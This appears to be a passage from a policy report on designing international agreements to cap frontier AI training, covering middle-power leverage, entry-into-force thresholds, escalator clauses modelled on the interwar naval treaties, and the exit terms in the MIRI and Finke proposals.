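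Data-centre sites give a few countries another kind of influence. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that middle powers adopt strategies to develop and use AI in their own interests. The United Arab Emirates has already done this. According to Chatham House, it gave up hope of full technological independence and used its money, energy and location to get access to advanced American models and huge investment in infrastructure. The UAE could in theory threaten to cut the power to those data centres. But although it signed the Call, it has done very well out of its alignment with Washington and would be among the first to lose from an embargo.

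Public spending may be a safer form of leverage. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, or 13.6% of the EU's GDP. Brookings recommends that governments use some of this money to build up suppliers in friendly countries. Governments could also require companies to accept tests and audits as a condition of their contracts. A company that refused would lose hospitals and ministries as customers but could still sell to everyone else. World trade rules would be less of an obstacle if the same tests applied to European and American models.

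### Could each superpower pressure members one at a time?

The most serious objection to the middle-power agreement is that the United States could put pressure on members individually. It could offer one an exemption, threaten another with tariffs and remind a third that it depends on American protection from Russia. China could also pressure members separately. Imposing penalties jointly spreads the responsibility across the coalition, but it doesn't prevent the United States from retaliating against some members more than others.

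In a hypothetical coalition of ten, each member values the agreement at 5 and pays 2 to enforce it, so each gains 3. Washington then threatens one member with a further loss of 6 unless it leaves. If the others would carry on without it, that member saves 8 by leaving (the 2 for enforcement and the threatened 6) and still enjoys the benefits. The other nine could pay it 8 to stay, which costs them about 0.9 each and leaves them better off than if the agreement collapsed. If Washington threatened two members, the other eight could still protect them at a cost of 2 each. If it threatened three, the remaining seven would have to pay 24 in total, or about 3.4 each, which is more than they gain from the agreement. If members give in to the threats, Washington avoids the cost of carrying them out.

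Brookings expects the United States to react even to a much less confrontational coalition. Washington might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use its security relationships to discourage members, or restrict chip imports under Section 232, an American law covering imports that threaten national security.

In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft US State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The draft tells governments that they can't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is aimed at China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but it never names China, and its wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. Kazakhstan might be the first country affected, because it has signed Pax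 Silica, joined the Chinese organisation and endorsed the Call. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter.

One of the researchers behind the middle-power agreement has accepted that the objection is a good one and that the first version didn't address it, and has suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. These would help only if they were worse than what Washington threatened, and a government that expected pressure from both sides might not join at all. Compensating threatened members seems more promising because it makes joining less frightening, but richer members would have to pay for it.

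The researcher also answered that the plan needs governments deeply convinced of the danger. A leader who believes that even the best outcome of the race would end their country's independence will be hard to buy off with a tariff exemption. That is plausible, but very few governments, even among the signatories of the Call, seem close to being that convinced.

A superpower that thinks superintelligence is a few years away may accept enormous losses to build it first, so even total economic isolation might not stop it. The plan's supporters reply that an embargo could still slow the superpower down while other countries prepared stronger measures, but those would include military threats, which are least credible against a nuclear power. The agreement would therefore have its best chance early, before the superpowers are as committed, but most of its potential members are least worried then.

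### A way to bring the two powers to terms?

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that the middle powers instead use their influence to help the United States stay ahead of China in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. They would host data centres, invest in American AI companies and keep selling chips. If the United States cut off their access, they could threaten to sell to China instead. They could also ask the superpowers to slow down, but Forethought expects that the United States might refuse, and it sees a slowdown as a way to gain time.

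However, this approach leaves the middle powers dependent on the United States for their safety. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper from the team behind the middle-power agreement, calls alliance with one superpower the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the chosen superpower wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a devastating war and then respects its allies' independence. But the alternative would also use up the middle powers' leverage, because South Korea can't both promise Washington a reliable supply of memory chips and threaten to withhold them over a training run.

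In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, though they accept that these countries don't control whether or how anyone builds the technology. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht also urges safety advocates to turn from global governance to national interests. This priority is sensible for a government that thinks it can't affect the race, but it offers little protection if the race ends in a loss of control, which would also harm countries that had adapted well.

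On its own, a coalition without the United States and China would limit very little frontier development, because most of it happens in those two countries. The coalition could still stop companies from moving to its members' territory to avoid limits elsewhere, and it could share tests and incident reports. These measures are worthwhile, but they don't require embargoes or a right of self-defence.

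The middle-power agreement makes more sense as a way to change the two superpowers' incentives. As the coalition grew, staying outside would do a superpower more harm, and each could damage the other by joining first. If China joined, for example, China, the 20 countries and the rest of the EU would together account for about 42% of the world's GDP, and the United States would face an embargo from both its main trading partners and its main rival. But China would have to stop its own companies at the cap before it knew whether the embargo would stop American ones. If the embargo failed, China would have made its second place permanent, which Beijing already fears a deal would do. Washington would probably also see the coalition as a Chinese project and push even harder to break it up. The two are therefore more likely to join at the same time than one after the other.

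In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI argues that the United States and China together could bring in other AI developers or suppress their work. The middle powers may be most useful in making a deal between the two easier. They could train inspectors whom both countries would trust more than each other's, agree on tests before they are needed, and promise not to sell chips to countries that stay out. None of this requires threatening Washington, but if the middle powers already required audits in their markets, both superpowers would have a reason to help write the rules.

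Britain could do much of the organising. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help coordinate the middle powers, and notes that Burnham, in his speech to the General Assembly, committed the country to leading work on a global agreement. LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to arrive at the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 with a shared safety agenda and clear red lines.

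## How should membership, entry into force and exit be designed?

The rules for starting, joining and leaving an agreement affect how much damage one absent state can do. Requiring every important state to ratify the agreement before it starts gives each of them a veto, but if it can start without them, the first members may restrain themselves while a holdout keeps developing frontier AI. Governments are more willing to join an agreement they can leave, but they can rely less on partners who are also free to leave.

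### When should the agreement take effect?

A treaty binds nobody until it enters into force, and its drafters choose the conditions for that. The simplest condition is a set number of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 and took effect 180 days after the 65th. Hungary became the 65th country to ratify in October 1996, so the treaty would take effect the following April with or without the United States. Krepon credits that deadline with helping to win the Senate's approval. A simple count gives a holdout no veto and can even put pressure on it to join. But an AI treaty that needed only 30 ratifications could take effect among 30 countries with no frontier developers, and its cap on training would then restrict no frontier development.

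A weighted test for entry into force tries to stop a treaty from taking effect before it covers enough of the activity it limits. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, according to a legal history from the United Nations. Finding 55 countries was easy, but the United States had produced about 36% of the group's emissions. Once it refused to ratify, the others couldn't reach 55% without Russia, which had produced about 17%. The US refusal had therefore given Russia a veto, which Russia seems to have traded for EU support for its entry to the World Trade Organization. The EU agreed to that support in May 2004, on the same day that President Putin promised to speed up ratification. The protocol took effect in February 2005.

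The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, can't take effect until every state on a list of 44 has ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified, but nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

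Negotiators knew the list was risky. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), by an international physicians' group, counts it among the main disputes over the final draft. According to The Strategist's *powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, the United States would have accepted a rule that required the five recognised nuclear powers and a certain number of other countries. China insisted on India, Israel and Pakistan as well, Russia wouldn't join without China, and Britain also wanted the strict formula. India saw the list as an attempt to coerce it, and its ambassador said it would not sign, "not now, not ever," while the formula remained. India then blocked consensus at the talks, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. A year later, the Acronym Institute's *Objectives and Implementation* warned that the treaty might be signed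 but remain unable to enter into force.

When a treaty can't enter into force until every state on a list ratifies it, the holdouts can also wait for each other. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, for example, expected China to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty if the United States did. The treaty's supporters can use their conferences to urge the missing states to ratify, but they can't waive the requirement. In a declaration from the 2025 conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they regretted many years without progress among those states.

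The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has been useful even though it has not entered into force. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. Monitoring stations already operate provisionally, but inspectors can't make short-notice visits until the treaty takes effect (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small test in June 2020. The seismic data are inconclusive, and there is no inspection team to send. An AI agreement without inspections would probably face such disputes more often, because an illegal training run can look just like a legal one from outside.

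### What would these formulas mean for AI?

An AI agreement could measure each country's weight by its share of the world's AI chips. As a rough guide, the table uses the earlier figures for the largest known AI clusters: 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else.

| Condition for taking effect | Could the United States block it alone? | Could China block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
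| Any 30 states | No | No |
| 30 states with 55% of the world's AI chips | Yes | No |
| 30 states with 88% of the world's AI chips | Yes | Yes |
| 30 states with 55% of the AI chips outside the United States | No | Yes |
| A list of the United States, China, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Yes | Yes, and so could each of the other three |

Kyoto's 55% threshold would work badly here. The United States could meet it alone, so the agreement might take effect without China, and the United States would be unlikely to ratify on those terms. A threshold of 88% would require both countries. The middle-power agreement bases its threshold on GDP and population so that neither country has a veto, but its members would then have to confront both.

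An entry-into-force threshold based on countries' shares of AI chips also needs a reference date, because those shares change. If China's share fell to 9%, for example, the other countries could meet an 88% threshold without it. The Kyoto Protocol avoided this problem by always using 1990 emissions. An AI treaty could similarly use chip counts from before the negotiations, so that no government could gain a veto by stockpiling chips. But those counts would soon be out of date, and governments could dispute them from the start because of smuggled chips.

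A better approach would be to start different parts of the agreement at different times. Chip registers, incident reports and inspections could begin after 20 or 30 ratifications, while the cap would take effect only once both the United States and China had ratified. Inspectors would then gain experience early, and no country would have to stop its own developers while its main rival stayed out. However, either superpower could still delay the cap indefinitely.

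The drafters could also let each state waive an entry-into-force condition for itself. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, set very strict conditions but let states waive them. It took effect in 1969 among the countries that did so, and Argentina, Brazil and Chile came fully under it in 1994. A waiver would let the United States accept a cap without China, though the current administration clearly doesn't want to.

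### Who should be able to join, and who should decide?

Admitting any state that declares its chips and accepts inspectors would be safer than membership by invitation. Invitation would let a small group agree quickly and keep out governments that wanted to join only to obstruct. But members can misuse their control over admission, and an AI agreement needs as few outsiders as possible.

Taiwan needs a special arrangement, because it makes most of the advanced chips but most governments don't recognise it as a state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

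Membership is worth less to a state that has no say in the rules. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council, which starts with only the United States and China, can unanimously amend the whole agreement. Avela, the hypothetical country with no AI industry, could join under one set of rules and later be bound by another without a vote on the change.

A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shares power more widely. It accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and gives every party one vote in an annual conference. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members that the conference elects. Eight council votes could approve an inspection of an American data centre even if the United States objected, but a single party could block an amendment to the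 main text. Avela would probably prefer this version, while the United States and China would prefer the other.

### What could make joining worthwhile?

Members could reserve some benefits for themselves. In the earlier example of ten equal states, a state gained 5 by leaving the full agreement. If members received something worth more than 5 that outsiders couldn't get, every state would do better inside, however many others had joined, so membership need not stall at a small group.

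The MIRI draft makes chips a benefit of membership by denying them to non-parties. Members could also share computing centres, approved medical models and technical help, with richer countries paying much of the cost, as they do through the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. This would appeal to Avela much more than to Castrel, which already has frontier developers. Technical help also carries a risk, because engineers who learn to run a large cluster for hospitals could later run one for a forbidden project.

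Conditional commitments might help with governments that would accept a limit but don't want to go first. In 2007 the EU promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never adopted the higher target, partly because nobody had defined "comparable" precisely. An American promise to apply a cap on the day China admitted inspectors to its data centres would be much easier to check. The cap and the inspections would have to start on the same day, or each government could wait for the other, as governments have with the nuclear test ban.

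Governments that aren't ready for limits could begin with transparency. An appendix to the MIRI draft describes one possible route:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other before major training runs.
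3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, while other countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full agreement takes effect, including the training cap.

Two later stages cover research into making superintelligence safe and then applying the results. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 would fit the second stage. This sequence could attract governments that support testing but reject limits, and inspectors could find problems before much depended on them.

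But a government could join the early stages and refuse to go further. If the first three stages took a year each, the compute needed for a given capability would fall at least 27-fold before the cap began, and companies that expected the cap would have three years to stockpile chips. The stages therefore need dates, and tracking chips should come before anything that takes a long time to negotiate.

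### How the naval treaties let parties exceed their limits

Even a government that wants to join may worry about being overtaken by an outsider. The main naval powers faced this problem when they agreed to limit their warships between the world wars, and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 included what became known as an escalator clause. If a party thought that an outsider's new ships threatened its security, it could exceed its own limit for that type of ship after telling the other parties how much it would add and why. The others could then make a proportionate increase.

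Britain invoked the clause in July 1936 because Hitler was building a navy that the Treaty of Versailles forbade, according to Time's *japan sub sea lord*. This let Britain keep 40,000 tons of destroyers above its limit. Japan then invoked the clause to keep 15,000 tons of old submarines, a newspaper reported in January 1937 (Papers Past's *Naval Freedom*). Germany's navy was hardly a threat to Japan, but Britain's use of the clause had allowed Japan to use it too.

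Japan renounced the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 on 29 December 1934, according to EBSCO. It then walked out of the next conference because Britain and the United States wouldn't allow it an equal fleet. According to *London Naval Treaties*, Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty without Japan in March 1936. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, and included an escalator clause.

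By early 1938 the United States, Britain and France suspected Japan of building larger battleships, but Japan wouldn't disclose its plans. In a telegram to London on 8 March, the US State Department (1938) said it wanted to invoke the clause and opposed any new upper limit. It also admitted it had "no completely convincing evidence" to justify using the article on construction by outsiders. France couldn't confirm the Japanese ships either, and it warned of the consequences of a first departure from the treaty, according to a statement in US State Department records. The United States went ahead anyway. Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reports that France promised to keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit, while Japanese naval circles said Japan would have to build bigger ships if others did.

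In June the three countries agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. The British government told Parliament that it had wanted a lower figure and would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard 1938). Germany, which had a separate treaty with Britain, signed a similar protocol on the same day, so suspicion of one outsider had loosened the limit for four countries.

The suspicion was correct: Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937. The clause let the parties respond without abandoning the treaty, but their new limit was still far below the *Yamato*'s tonnage. The treaty lapsed when war broke out in 1939.

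### Should an AI agreement have an escalator clause?

An escalator clause for AI might let parties train models above 10²⁴ FLOP once a non-party had done so. A government that feared being overtaken would find it much safer to join, because it could respond legally. The clause might also discourage an outsider from exceeding the cap, since doing so would free its rivals to exceed it too. When a party used the clause, the others would know, whereas they might not discover secret cheating.

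But if a single outsider such as Castrel was already training above the cap when the agreement took effect, the clause would free every party on the first day. It makes sense only if all the frontier builders have joined and the worry is that a country like Avela might start building later. A party that regretted joining could also use weak evidence of an outsider's training as an excuse to invoke the clause. That evidence might well be weaker than it was in 1938, because a training run can take weeks, whereas a battleship takes years to build.

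Matching the outsider may also be the wrong response. A rival model might offset Avela's advantage, much as another battleship could, if the danger is that Avela will use AI to dominate other countries. But if the danger is loss of control, every new builder adds to it. In the earlier example with three equally risky builders, the total risk would rise from 10% to 27.1% if the other two parties resumed building because the third had.

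Drafters could make the clause narrower than the naval ones by requiring the agreement's technical body to confirm the violation, capping parties at the level the outsider had reached, and ending the exemption after six months unless the parties renewed it. They could also use the same trigger for heavier penalties against the outsider, which would suit governments that mainly fear loss of control. However, a party that needed to respond quickly might leave the agreement rather than wait for the technical body.

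### How should the limits end?

Finke reviewed the exit terms of nine earlier treaties, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None of the treaties sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

Finke compares conditions under which parties to an AI agreement might raise the compute cap. The most important test is whether a condition reflects the real level of risk. The others are how much sovereignty it leaves governments, how easily they can verify it, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar.

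Of the possible conditions for ending the limits, progress in safety research and society's preparedness is the only one rated highly for accuracy, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but AI could be just as dangerous when the time runs out, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A year without serious AI incidents would be only weak evidence of safety, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident deliberately. Parties could also wait for a joint global AI project, but any country whose participation was required could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

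Finke recommends a five-year agreement under which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This would let governments start before experts had settled what counts as safe. But a party that wanted to resume building could reject every proposal and refuse an extension, so it would be safer for the limits to continue unless most parties voted to end them.

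### How much notice should a departing state give?

Finke would also let a party leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. This period is based on a scenario in which an outsider that had been far behind has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest frontier facility to date took about four. Parties that gave notice as soon as construction began would therefore be free to train again by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

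This calculation assumes that satellites spot the data centre immediately. If they took two months to find it, a party that then gave notice would remain bound by the agreement for two months after the outsider could start training. The timing would also be different under a low cap, because an outsider could install 1,000 chips in an existing building and, at the chip speed used earlier, reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Finke acknowledges that smaller facilities might take less time to build.

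Finke recommends an exit clause mainly because non-parties might build frontier AI, and would omit it if none realistically could. One reason Finke gives for omitting it is the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty is a poor precedent for having no exit, because any party could end it with two years' notice, as Japan did.

Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the other parties consent. Finke suggests that AI progress by a non-member might count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", which can justify leaving. But this exception covers only changes that the parties didn't foresee, and anyone drafting an AI treaty today would foresee this one.

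### The MIRI draft's wind-down

The MIRI draft has no end date. A party could leave after extraordinary events, but Article XV requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the party would have to show that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. Inspectors would make sure that all its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment were either moved to sites approved by the Executive Council or permanently disabled. After leaving, the state would still face sanctions, sabotage or military action if it tried to develop superintelligence.

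MIRI's researchers say these terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. They also mention stronger safeguards they left out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or chips that would stop working unless several countries renewed the chips' licences.

Finke and MIRI propose such different terms because they expect parties to respond differently to an outsider. Finke wants parties to be able to start building again before the outsider overtakes them, and assumes that they can't shut down each other's data centres. MIRI wants parties to stop the outsider, by force if necessary, and treats a departing member as another possible outsider. Under MIRI's terms, a party that gave notice of withdrawal when Castrel began a four-month construction project would remain bound for eight months after Castrel finished.

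MIRI's terms would work best against a country like Avela, which might have to give up a few thousand chips and couldn't easily replace them. They would be much harder to enforce against the United States, which would have to dismantle most of the world's AI computing power. A government determined to leave might expel the inspectors. The terms could also keep Castrel from joining, because a country that never joins doesn't promise to hand over the chips it already owns.

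Four months may be too little time for the other parties to respond to a departure, but a major power may not accept a year of dismantling. Drafters could let a state leave after four months but require that, until then, inspectors stay and its largest clusters remain switched off. The other parties would know when the danger might begin, though the departing state would still have its chips.

### Design choices and their costs

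| Design choice | Holdout problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple count of ratifications | One state can prevent the agreement from starting | Members may have no frontier developers to limit |
| Test based on AI chips | The agreement starts without the states that matter most | Gives the United States a veto at most thresholds, and shares change |
| List of named states | A rival stays out while others stop | Every state on the list has a veto |
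| Inspections before the cap | A holdout delays verification as well as limits | Early members admit inspectors before their rivals do |
| Benefits only for members | States enjoy others' restraint without joining | Richer members must pay, and frontier builders gain little |
| Conditional commitments | Governments fear going first | Each may wait for the others |
| Stages that begin with transparency | Governments aren't ready to accept limits | Gives developers time to stockpile chips and improve algorithms |
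| Escalator clause | Parties fear that an outsider will overtake them | One outsider can release everyone |
| Four months' notice | A party is stuck while an outsider builds | Other parties have little time to respond |
| Twelve-month wind-down and loss of chips | A party leaves and becomes a new holdout | Discourages the states with the most chips from joining |
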